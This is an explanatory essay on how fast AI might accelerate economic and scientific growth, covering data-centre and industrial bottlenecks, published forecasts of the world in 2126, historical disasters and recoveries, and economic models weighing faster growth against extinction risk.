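The largest AI sites have grown much faster than data centres as a whole. The IEA tracks 93 of them. Their combined capacity rose an estimated tenfold in the 24 months to September 2026, reaching 17 gigawatts and doubling about every seven months. At that pace, in about six years they would need as much power as all humanity uses today. The IEA expects them to have about 50 gigawatts when complete.

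Data centres take less time to build than the grid that supplies them. Panorama's *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio*, an Italian news report, gives two to three years for a data centre and about twice as long for a high-voltage line or substation. Plans to expand a whole grid can take 10 to 15 years. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, renewable power plants take one to five years, and transmission can take three to five times longer. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report* puts the total capacity of projects waiting for a grid connection worldwide at more than 2,500 gigawatts, though that includes power plants, batteries and data centres.

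Much of this time is spent waiting in a queue for equipment. Panorama reports that large transformers now take 24 to 48 months to arrive, up from 6 to 12. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter on the agency's work, gives waits of five years for gas turbines and one to two years for high-end memory, and says manufacturers are reluctant to build many new factories. They would presumably build more if they were confident that demand would keep rising, so today's waits are a poor guide to how fast a determined world could build, although the new factories would still take time.

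Companies can avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power. But the IEA calculates that a data centre running on its own gas plant needs generating capacity 30% to 70% above its demand, and gas turbines are scarce.

### Chip factories, mines and experiments

Engineers can start producing a new chip design within weeks, but building a new chip factory takes years. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024. Even when existing factories can make a better design, it spreads slowly. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months, from which Davidson and colleagues infer that replacing all existing chips would take roughly a year.

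Mines take even longer. Those that opened in the 2010s took more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to production, including about 12 years of exploration and feasibility studies. AI might shorten those 12 years considerably by interpreting geological surveys and planning the mine. Companies can also expand existing mines much faster than they can open new ones.

The length of a clinical trial depends partly on how long the disease takes to develop. In 2020, companies and regulators took about 11 months to get from the virus's genetic sequence to the first authorisation of a Covid-19 vaccine. They overlapped the phases of testing and manufactured doses before the results were in, and because infections were common, the trials soon had enough cases to compare. A treatment meant to prevent dementia twenty years later can't be tested that quickly unless researchers find an early sign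 that reliably predicts the outcome. AI might help them find one, but they would still have to follow patients long enough to confirm it.

Many other experiments have to run in real time. Crops need a growing season, and engineers testing whether a material lasts thirty years can only partly speed up its ageing with heat or radiation. Physicists who need a larger particle collider must first build it. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva had its first collisions in 2009, 15 years after its approval.

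Running more experiments at once doesn't help when each depends on the result of the one before. If a problem takes five one-year experiments in sequence, a million AI researchers can't solve it in a month. They might need only two experiments if they chose them better, but those would still take two years. As thinking and computing sped up, such experiments would increasingly limit the pace of research.

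### Factories that build more factories

If robots did the construction, economies could build much faster than they do now. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year with existing production methods. He gives the detailed calculations in separate posts and notes that Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought reached a similar estimate in 2025.

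The calculation uses US government tables from 2017 that record purchases among about 400 industries, such as how much steel goes into a dollar's worth of cars. It also uses data on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. Suppose that factories, mines and power plants worth $100 billion could replace their own worn-out parts and also make $60 billion worth of similar equipment in a year. If robots can operate the new equipment, it starts producing too, and the system doubles in a little over a year.

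Binder then adds costs and delays one at a time. The table assumes that plants run day and night, with normal stops for maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour, with all output reinvested | 10 months |
| Also the cost of robots and computing | 11 months |
| Also doubled equipment costs for mining and fossil fuels | 12 months |
| Also delays in construction and delivery | 14 months |
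| Also people consuming part of the output | 26 months |

Even the slowest of these means physical output growing about 38% a year. Binder doesn't convert this into gross world product, because prices would change too much for the comparison to be meaningful.

Construction delays have a small effect, because the economy can start many projects at once. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. In the table, construction is assumed to take about one year. If it took four years, the 11 months in the second row would become 17. Scarce minerals also have little effect, because mining makes up about 1% of output.

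Energy is a larger problem. Making enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil, and burning coal instead would badly damage the climate. Switching to solar power with batteries would lengthen the 11 months to about 18, and switching to nuclear power would lengthen them to 17. The solar figure is too optimistic because it assumes batteries that can supply power for only four hours, which Binder agrees is not enough.

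Binder's essay plays down the cost of robots. It assumes a price of $30,000 each, so a robot that runs day and night and replaces workers paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. The essay says that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing would not affect growth significantly. But by the tables in the original post, that increase would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to 18, a significant slowdown even though growth would still be very fast.

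Other assumptions make the estimate too low. Binder assumes production methods stay as they were in 2017, when companies designed them around human workers. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and other changes, and gives doubling times of four to eight months before accounting for consumption.

All these figures are for an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Machinery would make up about 17% of output, compared with 1% now. The transition would take several years, because the existing economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and then again in another two.

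Advanced chips might be a worse bottleneck than the calculation implies. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that chip production is extremely complex and has long lead times, so more money might not expand it quickly enough. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that companies could allow for the delays by starting more projects early. He conceded that he had not looked into this in detail, and that a chip shortage might not be visible in the tables because chips are counted within a larger industry. The objection seems good, because averages over 400 industries can't show whether one company can double its output of a single essential machine.

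Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder for Forethought's podcast in the episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* The person who reposted the episode on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. The comment is fair, because the calculation assumes AI and robots that can do all the work and can't show whether or when people will build them.

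### The fastest build-ups on record

Some industries have grown about as fast as Binder's automated economy would, but no large economy has.

| Build-up | Increase | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI sites that the IEA follows, 2024–2026 | 10-fold in two years | 7 months |
| American military aircraft made per year, 1940–1944 | About 16-fold in four years | 1 year |
| World solar power capacity, 2010–2024 | Almost 50-fold in 14 years | 2.5 years |
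| The whole American economy, 1940–1944 | About 1.8-fold in four years | 5 years |

American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944. The government could shift steel, machine tools and workers to aircraft from other industries, such as cars. An entire economy can't expand this way, because it has no other industries to draw from. American output still grew by 17% to 19% a year from 1941 to 1943, partly because millions of people who had been unemployed in the Depression went to work. Growth in aircraft production also slowed as production approached its peak, falling to only about an eighth in 1944.

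People did the work in all of these cases, and robots would remove the shortage of workers, so the cases don't refute Binder's estimate. But they suggest that the early years would be difficult. Binder expects robot production to go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that production now doubles about every three years, and that a shortage of high-precision gears limits humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, or 30 times current output. Going from today's output to 10 million a year in five years would mean doubling every six or seven months. Manufacturers could probably do that only by converting factories that make other things, as they did for aircraft. Car factories are a candidate, since they use similar parts and make tens of millions of vehicles a year.

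### How long a steep stretch could last

Suppose robots can do all the work, the first few years of building are over, and output doubles every 14 to 26 months. If energy use grows at the same rate, it reaches 60 times today's level after 7 to 13 years. Waste heat then starts to matter, unless most of the energy is solar. Growing by the full factor of 6,000 takes 15 to 27 years. Better efficiency would add a few years to these times, but shortages, regulation or public opposition to covering the land with solar panels could stop growth much earlier.

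People might also run out of things they want. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. Countries competing for military power, or anyone with a sufficiently ambitious project, could keep building long after that.

Growth would probably slow well before it reached a hard limit, following the S-shaped curve that Genewein and colleagues consider typical of finite natural systems. Physical limits allow explosive growth on Earth for years or perhaps a few decades, but not for a century. At 10% a year, the 6,000-fold increase would take about 90 years. If growth is much faster, the steep part would be over for most of the next century, unless industry expands into space.

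## Descriptions of the world a hundred years ahead

People who describe the world of 2126 disagree about whether explosive growth will come, how large it would make the economy, and whether humans would still make the important decisions. Several expect a world that someone from 2026 would not recognise. The changes since 1926 provide a comparison for judging how large a change that would be.

### The change since 1926

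The older figures in this table are estimates.

| Measure | 1926 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World population | About 2 billion | About 8 billion |
| American output per person, in today's prices | About $15,000 | About $90,000 |
| American life expectancy at birth | 57 years | 79 years |
| American babies who die in their first year, per 1,000 | 73 | About 6 |
| World energy use | About 2 terawatts | About 20 terawatts |
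| Three-minute call from New York to London | Not for sale; $75 from 1927, about $1,400 today | Practically free |

A visitor from 1926 would recognise much of today's world. Cities already had cars, cinemas, lifts and electric light. John Logie Baird demonstrated a crude television in London that January, and Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in March. Antibiotics, nuclear weapons, computers and genetic engineering would be new to the visitor. Much of the politics would be new too, because in 1926 the British Empire ruled about a quarter of humanity and British women could not vote until they were 30.

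Per-person growth of about 1.8% a year was enough for all this. The visitor would be bewildered at first but could probably learn to live in 2026 within months. An unrecognisable world would require several changes of this size, or one of a new kind, such as a population of non-human minds.

### Another century at about 2%

If income per person grows 2% a year until 2126, it will rise about sevenfold. The average person in the world would then have roughly twice what the average American has now. This change would be like that of the past century, and a person from 2026 could presumably cope with it about as well as the visitor from 1926 could cope with today's world.

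The best-known argument for a gradual future is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They argue that inventing better AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and companies to adopt those products each have their own speed limits, and they expect the large effects to take decades. In the world they describe, AI is far more advanced than in 2025, but people and organisations control it, and supervising AI makes up a growing part of people's jobs.

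Narayanan and Kapoor do not themselves forecast a century of 2% growth, however. They repeat in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they don't know what comes after the world they describe. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial society but could not have predicted computers.

They restated their position with a colleague in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They think AI company heads who predict a century of progress within a few years often ignore this. They also criticise people who identify bottlenecks, such as clinical trials that take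 years, without asking how to make them faster.

That attitude is sensible, but it makes their argument a poor guide to 2126, because people can remove many bottlenecks in a hundred years. Factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric motors, and two changes that slow would fit into the next century. The Substack writer oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the effects may be gradual only at first. Coey notes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that even Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links allows for a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Growth could then be just taking off in 2126.

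### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine that all the discoveries and inventions ordinary progress would bring by 2125 arrive within ten years. They think AI will probably cause something like this, and their argument begins with the supply of research labour.

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. By one estimate, AI's research effort, measured by the number of people needed to do the same work, grows about 25-fold a year. This is because running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year, while the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. AI's contribution starts small, but once it equals that of human researchers, total research effort grows at nearly AI's rate.

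MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century in a decade would require research effort to rise 600-fold over the ten years, almost doubling every year. A tenfold rise would not be enough, because an ordinary century of progress depends on a growing research workforce. At 4% annual growth, a hundred years of research add up to about 1,260 years of work at today's level. Doing all of it in ten years takes 126 times today's effort on average. If effort starts at today's level and grows at a constant rate, it has to end about 850 times higher. (With human research growing at 3.6% instead of 4%, the figure is close to their 600.)

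Duplicated work raises the required increase in research effort to about 25,000-fold, if doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. But MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative projection is a ten-millionfold rise in the decade after AI matches human researchers, even if training runs stop getting larger and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Their projection of how much thinking AI can supply could therefore be about 400 times too high and still meet the requirement.

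To account for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply the required research effort by ten, which may be far too little. If the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is one half, even infinitely good AI would have to take over tasks worth about 91% of research spending to raise research effort 126-fold. They reply that AI could get far more out of each experiment, that simulations could replace some experiments, and that robots could eventually run the rest.

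Progress could be uneven. Mathematics and computer science could advance so far that the average across fields reached a century's worth of progress in a decade, even if medicine and particle physics made none. Someone living through such a decade might see astonishing software and theory but still be waiting for a cure for dementia.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects biology to be one of the fast fields. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of progress in biology. He thinks a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei bases his factor of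 ten on his judgement about how biologists make discoveries rather than on a growth model.

Amodei describes a "compressed 21st century" in which AI would bring the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and some must wait for the results of others. But many discoveries don't depend on one another, so he is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

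Amodei expects this to prevent or cure nearly all natural infectious diseases and most mental illness, prevent Alzheimer's, and cut cancer deaths by 95% or more. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 87% in a century and take almost 150 years to fall by 95%, so his cancer forecast goes somewhat beyond a compressed century.

Amodei's forecast that human lifespan will double to about 150 years is much bolder. He calls it "on trend", since life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century, but he acknowledges that most of the rise came from preventing early deaths. An American who reached 65 in the 1920s could expect to live about 12 more years, compared with almost 20 today. That gain of eight years in about a century is a weak precedent for adding seventy. If Amodei is right, many people who are 50 in 2026 could still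 be alive in 2126.

In a LessWrong discussion of Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, a reader objected that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only a little cleverer than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. Amodei responds in a footnote that AI will probably improve itself, but that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues think AI might instead cause a series of transformations, so the first compressed decade might be followed by others.

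Both forecasts cover only about a decade, so the world of 2126 also depends on the ninety years that follow. If progress stopped after the fast decade, the world of 2126 would have roughly the same technology as the 2% world, but would have reached it generations earlier. If progress instead returned to its old pace, the world would have made about 190 years of progress at that pace by 2126. At 2% growth a year, that would make people 43 times as rich as today, roughly equal to the increase since 1926 happening twice in a row.

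The speed would matter even if progress then stopped, because people would have to make important decisions in a hurry. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the past century at ten times the speed. The first test of an atomic bomb would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis. People would still think at their usual speed, so it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

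Transformative AI could bring new biological weapons, machines that build objects atom by atom, reliable lie detectors, and drones so small that one for every person on Earth would fit into a large aircraft hangar. People might also have to decide what rights to give digital beings, who may claim resources in space, and what constitution a world government should have. Some of these decisions could be very hard to reverse. A dictator with a loyal automated army and bureaucracy, for example, would no longer need soldiers and officials who are willing to obey. A few people in the 2030s might settle the most important questions for the world of 2126.

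### Digital minds and settlement of space

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society whose inhabitants are mostly software. Hanson supposes that engineers learn to scan a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. He calls such a copy an em, short for emulation. An em can do the same work as the original person, and anyone with the hardware can make more copies. Competition among ems pushes wages down to about the cost of running one.

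Most ems in this world are copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people. A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human, so it experiences a year in about nine hours. The economy doubles roughly every month. Humans can no longer compete for jobs. Those who own property live on the income from it, away from the crowded cities of computers where ems work.

Hanson expects this era to last only a year or two before something else replaces it. That is about as long as the Earth's energy limits would allow if energy use also doubled every month. So unless ems arrive very late in the century, the era Hanson describes would be over well before 2126.

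The book's main weakness is assuming that brain emulation will come before other AI that can do most human work. Language models have made this look unlikely. Researchers have mapped the connections in a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but a human brain has about 86 billion. Amodei thinks uploading a mind is almost certainly possible in principle, but probably not within ten years of powerful AI. Hanson's argument about wages doesn't depend on scanned brains, though, because companies can also copy other AI systems.

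Karnofsky's essay series *The Most Important Century* (2021) assumes the more likely order, in which AI automates science first and the resulting technology might then make digital people possible. He estimated a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Digital people could copy themselves, live in any virtual surroundings and settle in space without needing air. Whoever controlled their surroundings might also be able to make some rules permanent, so this century's decisions could shape a civilisation that spread through the galaxy and lasted billions of years.

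Little of that expansion could be complete by 2126. Nothing that leaves Earth now could be more than 100 light years away by then, and the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. A person from 2026 might find industry throughout the solar system and probes on their way to nearby stars, but would probably be more shocked to find that most minds were no longer human.

It would be a remarkable coincidence to live in the most important of what may be millions of centuries. Karnofsky replies that even if humanity took 100,000 years to spread through the galaxy, people alive now would be extraordinarily early in its history. This is a good answer to the claim that his view is too strange to be true, but it doesn't show that this century is the decisive one. It would be decisive only if AI automates research soon and whoever is in charge at the time can make their choices last.

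Nobody knows whether digital minds would have experiences, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to build vast numbers of them before finding out. Asking the systems would not settle the question, because companies would have reasons to make some act as if they had feelings and to train others to deny having any. In this version of 2126, there could be trillions of digital minds, with no way to tell whether any of them were enjoying the new wealth.

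### A shrinking population

The gloomiest of these futures could happen without a disaster. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Charles Jones (2022) studied what happens to income if the population keeps shrinking. Fewer people produce fewer new ideas each year, and income eventually almost stops rising. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet".

Suppose income per person grows 1% a year at first while the population falls 1% a year. If ideas get harder to find as fast as earlier studies suggest, income per person eventually levels off at 60% to 90% above its starting point. By Jones's formula, it rises 43% to 55% in the first hundred years, and then grows less than 0.2% a year. If ideas did not get harder to find, it would level off at 170% above its starting point.

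Governments could encourage people to have more children, but they might act too late. In a version of the model where families choose how many children to have, even the best policy fails once technology is growing by less than about 0.1% a year. With so few new ideas left to gain, extra people no longer bring enough benefit to justify raising them.

Birth rates have fallen faster than the United Nations expected. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) gives a world average of 2.2 births per woman in 2025, barely above the 2.1 needed to keep the population stable. APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, a Russian news report, describes a study by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think fertility probably fell below replacement in 2026. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion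 in 2056, while the UN's main forecast is a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

In the UN's low-birth-rate scenario, the world's population falls to 7.0 billion by 2100. If it then shrank by 1% a year, about 5.4 billion people would be alive in 2126, close to the number in 1990. The population would be older than today's, and many towns would be empty. Most people would be richer than today, because the population would not begin to decline until the 2050s and economic growth would take decades to fade.

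Jones says that his scenario is not a forecast, and that AI might produce enough ideas to keep incomes rising. For the scenario to come true, AI would have to fall far short of expectations, and its results in mathematics already make that less likely. It could still be nearly useless in the slower, experimental sciences.

### What the income figures would mean

In these scenarios, income in 2126 is about 1.5 to 43 times today's level, though it is hard to say what that figure would mean in a society of digital minds. Income comparisons become less informative as the world changes more, because economists base them on the prices of goods that exist at both dates. In 1924, President Coolidge's 16-year-old son died of an infected blister. Antibiotics that might have saved him now cost a few dollars, but nobody could have bought them in 1924, whatever their income.

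Measured growth in output can depend enormously on which prices economists use, even when the goods are the same. Suppose an economy makes 100 loaves of bread at $1 each and one unit of computing for $100. Later it makes 200 loaves, still at $1, and a million units of computing at a hundredth of a cent each. Output has risen about 500,000-fold if measured at the old prices, but has only tripled if measured at the new ones.

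Statisticians normally deal with this by comparing each year with the next and multiplying the results together. This works well if most goods remain on sale from one year to the next, but if half were new every year, little would be left to compare. Life expectancy, energy use and the hours people have to work for a meal would then be better guides than total output.

An average also doesn't show who receives the gains. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect explosive growth to favour owners of capital and land if machines replace workers and governments don't redistribute income. According to the *World Inequality Report 2022*, the poorest half of the world's adults received about 8.5% of income but owned only 2% of wealth. If output rose tenfold and income were divided as wealth is now, the poorest half would still receive, on average, more than twice what it does now. But people in that half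 who owned nothing and could no longer find work would depend entirely on others' generosity or on political power they might have lost.

Economic gaps between countries could also widen. Suppose two countries follow the same curve towards a finite-time singularity, one of them a year behind. When the leader has ten years left before the curve becomes vertical, it produces 10% more than the follower. With one year left it produces twice as much, and with five weeks left about eleven times as much. If both grew exponentially instead, the ratio between them would stay constant. Even a brief acceleration could therefore decide which country had the most power in 2126.

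### How well such forecasts have done

John Maynard Keynes's essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) is the most famous hundred-year forecast in economics. Writing during a severe slump, when many people expected decline, Keynes predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold by 2030, or 1.4% to 2.1% a year. He assumed that there would be no important wars and no large increase in population. Although there was a world war and the world's population quadrupled, American income per person is now about six times its 1930 level and British income nearly five times, both within his range.

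Keynes also thought people would have so much that they would need to work only 15 hours a week, or about 780 hours a year. Americans worked roughly 2,300 hours a year in the late 1920s and still work about 1,800. Even Germans, who work some of the shortest hours in the rich world, average more than 1,300. People have taken some of the gains as longer schooling and retirement, but they have mostly chosen to earn and buy more. Keynes knew that the desire to be better off than others might have no limit, but he didn't expect it to keep people at work.

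John Elfreth Watkins, an American journalist, asked scientists and scholars what the next hundred years would bring and published their answers in the *Ladies' Home Journal* in December 1900. He correctly predicted wireless telephone calls around the world, colour photographs sent over long distances, ready-cooked meals and taller Americans. He wrongly predicted that there would be no mosquitoes, that the letters C, X and Q would disappear from everyday English, and that America would have 350 to 500 million people. It had about 281 million in 2000. He expected Americans to live to 50 on average, but they lived to 77.

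Most of Watkins's correct predictions extended technology that engineers already had in 1900, such as the telephone or the refrigerator. He was worse at predicting what people would decide to do with their language, families and cities. His record looks better than that of forecasters in general because people reprint old predictions when some of them come true.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how the American historian Henry Adams took the doubling rate of coal output as a guide to all technological progress, and eventually to human thought. In 1909 he wrongly predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Von Foerster later made the same kind of error about population with his doomsday curve.

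A few famous cases can't show how reliable long-range forecasting is. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser reviewed forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score, few forecasters had said how confident they were, and researchers had rarely compared the results with a simple rule, such as assuming that trends would continue. Evidence about forecasts made a hundred years ahead is much scarcer.

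In 2021 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo forecast only the five years to 2026, but his forecast failed in much the same way as Keynes's and Watkins's. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but report that those about its effects on society were mostly wrong even about the direction of change, as he has acknowledged.

Some features of 2126 are easier to predict than others. Physical limits will still apply. People will probably still want health, comfort, company and status. Many technologies that now exist as crude prototypes will probably be common, as television and rockets became after 1926. If the growth trend continues, average income is predictable to within a factor of a few, since a century of growth at 3% a year makes it about seven times as large as a century at 1%.

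Population is predictable for a few decades at most, and forecasts for 2060 already differ by about a billion people. Laws, borders, beliefs and who holds power are even harder to predict because they depend on decisions that nobody has made yet. In the scenarios with very advanced AI, those decisions determine most of what the world would be like.

We can't tell from past forecasts whether the trend will break. Keynes did well by assuming that growth would continue at about its recent pace, and Adams did badly by assuming that it would keep accelerating. But Keynes's method would have failed in 1820, just before growth in income per person took off.

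## Past disasters, and models of growth with extinction risk

A disaster could also break the trend. Wars, plagues and depressions have often set economies back by years and sometimes by generations, but growth has always resumed somewhere. The historical record cannot include human extinction, so economists use models to weigh that risk against the benefits of faster growth.

### What disasters did to output

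The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans from 1347 to 1351. England's population fell from about 4.8 million to 2.6 million and did not recover until the seventeenth century. Total output fell too, but the survivors had more land and tools each, and the real wages of English labourers roughly doubled over the next hundred years. The plague left fields, buildings and most knowledge intact. Europeans went on improving their ships and clocks, and began printing with movable type around 1450.

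Annual figures exist for modern disasters. *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (Barro and Ursúa, 2008) found 152 falls of at least 10% in output per person across 36 countries, with an average fall of 21%. The Second World War did the most damage, with output per person falling by 74% in Germany and by half in Japan. The First World War and the Great Depression came next, and Barro ranked the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 fourth, according to Marketplace (2009). The true losses were probably larger, because countries often stop collecting statistics during their worst years. Malaysia and Singapore, for example, have no figures for most of the Second World War, so Barro and Ursúa left them out.

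Germany and Japan both regained their earlier income per person by the mid-1950s. In Germany this took average growth of more than 10% a year for a decade. Both countries then kept growing quickly until the 1970s and became far richer than their pre-war trends implied. They still had skilled workers, they could copy American technology, and they received American aid. West German industry had more machinery in 1945 than in 1936, because wartime investment had exceeded the bomb damage. Much of the collapse came from broken railways, worthless money and a lack of trade, which took less time to fix than building an industry from nothing would have taken.

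Most recoveries are less complete. Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2010), in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, studied consumption in 24 countries. In the average disaster, consumption fell by about 30% over six years. Roughly half of that loss, about 15% of consumption, was permanent. At 2% annual growth, this puts a country eight years behind where it would have been. Other research they cite found no recovery after financial crises, a partial recovery after civil wars and a strong recovery in cities after large shocks.

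A country can lose output permanently without its growth slowing permanently. In Barro and Ursúa's data, average growth per person was 1.5% a year from 1870 to 1913 and 1.4% from 1914 to 1947, a period with two world wars and the Depression. From 1948 to 2006 it was 2.8%. The United States was almost alone in returning to its pre-1914 trend line. Most other countries moved to a new path, often a higher one.

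### Lost techniques and rebuilding

Societies can lose technology as well as output, usually when only a few people know how to use it. The Tasmanians' loss of bone tools is one example. In Greece, only palace scribes seem to have known how to write, and after the palaces fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks went without writing for about 400 years.

Rich countries can lose technical knowledge too. The United States stopped making a classified warhead material, code-named Fogbank, around 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process and most of the experts had left. Engineers took years to produce the material again, partly because the original process had depended on an impurity that nobody had known was important. They had the rest of a modern economy to help them, whereas people after a general collapse would face thousands of such problems at once without that help.

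Survivors would also have advantages that the first industrial societies lacked. They would have millions of books and know that engines, vaccines and radio are possible. Ruined cities would contain refined steel and copper in larger amounts than any mine. If a disaster killed 99% of humanity, about 80 million people would remain, slightly more than the population of the United States in 1900, when it was already a leading industrial country. At 1% growth a year, the population would return to eight billion after about 460 years.

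But those 80 million might be scattered, hungry and at war. Miners have also used up much of the coal and oil that simple tools can reach. Charcoal and water power could replace some of it, and Brazil still makes some of its iron with charcoal, but an industrial revolution without easily mined coal would probably be slower. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that survivors would do so again. Industrialisation began independently only once, and other countries then copied it, so we can't tell how likely it was. Rebuilding seems more likely than not if tens of millions survive, but it could take centuries.

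### The arithmetic of recovery and extinction

Faster growth greatly shortens recovery from a disaster that people survive.

| Fall in output | Time to regain the old level at 3% growth | At 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 years | 5 months |
| 50% | 23 years | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 78 years | 9 years |
| 99% | 156 years | 18 years |

An economy can regain its old level of output more easily than it can return to its old growth path. If output halves and then grows at 3% a year as before, the economy stays 23 years behind that path permanently. To catch up, it would have to grow faster, for example at 6% a year for 24 years.

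The last column also assumes that whatever drives 30% growth survives the disaster. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers a world where AI runs everything and then stops working, leaving people with factories they can't operate. Suppose AI has raised output 14-fold in ten years, and losing it returns output to its original level. At 3% growth, output would take 89 years to regain its peak.

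Extinction is permanent, so the total risk over time matters most. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. A risk of 1% a year comes to 63% within a century. Any constant risk, however small, makes extinction certain eventually. Humanity can expect a long future only if the annual risk falls towards zero quickly enough. If it started at 0.1% and fell by 2% each year, the total risk over all future time would be only about 5%.

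We can't estimate these risks from past disasters, because no recorded disaster was both global and final, and if one had been, nobody would be here to study it. The Black Death never reached the Americas, and Germany and Japan rebuilt after the Second World War with help from countries in much better condition. Human survival so far suggests that natural disasters are unlikely to kill everyone. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate of less than one chance in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% per century. That estimate doesn't cover dangers that people have created since 1945.

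### How much risk faster growth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends mostly on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's well-being. Well-being can't rise past a ceiling if γ is above 1, however much people consume.

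To compare consumption with survival, Jones needs a value for life. Americans' choices imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption. If γ is 2 and death counts as zero, well-being in a year is then 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Well-being is 6 now, would be 6.5 if consumption doubled, and approaches 7 as consumption grows without limit, which is only a sixth better than today.

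In the first of Jones's two models, society decides how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones says these risks are "completely made up" to show how the trade-off works. Another year is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption, because 10% growth is ten times the 1% risk. A year of life is initially worth six years' consumption, and this multiple rises as people get richer. With γ at 1, it rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times as rich but carry a one in three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

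If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the limit drops from ten years' consumption to five. A year of life is already worth six years' consumption, so society should never switch the AI on, even if γ is 1. A small difference in a risk that nobody can measure can therefore change the best choice from running the AI for 40 years to never running it.

In the second model, the risk comes all at once, when society adopts the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and people live to 100 on average.

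| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | 10% growth, and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the middle row, for example, the future without AI is worth 325 in the model's units. Growth of 10% raises this to 342, and infinite consumption raises it to 350. With 10% growth, society should accept the AI if 342 times the chance of survival exceeds 325, which allows a risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%, because ordinary growth would bring people much of the way to the ceiling anyway.

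Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because an extra year of life does not lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI also halves the death rate, the future is worth 458 and the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Part of this increase comes from a larger population, since fewer deaths mean more people alive at any time.

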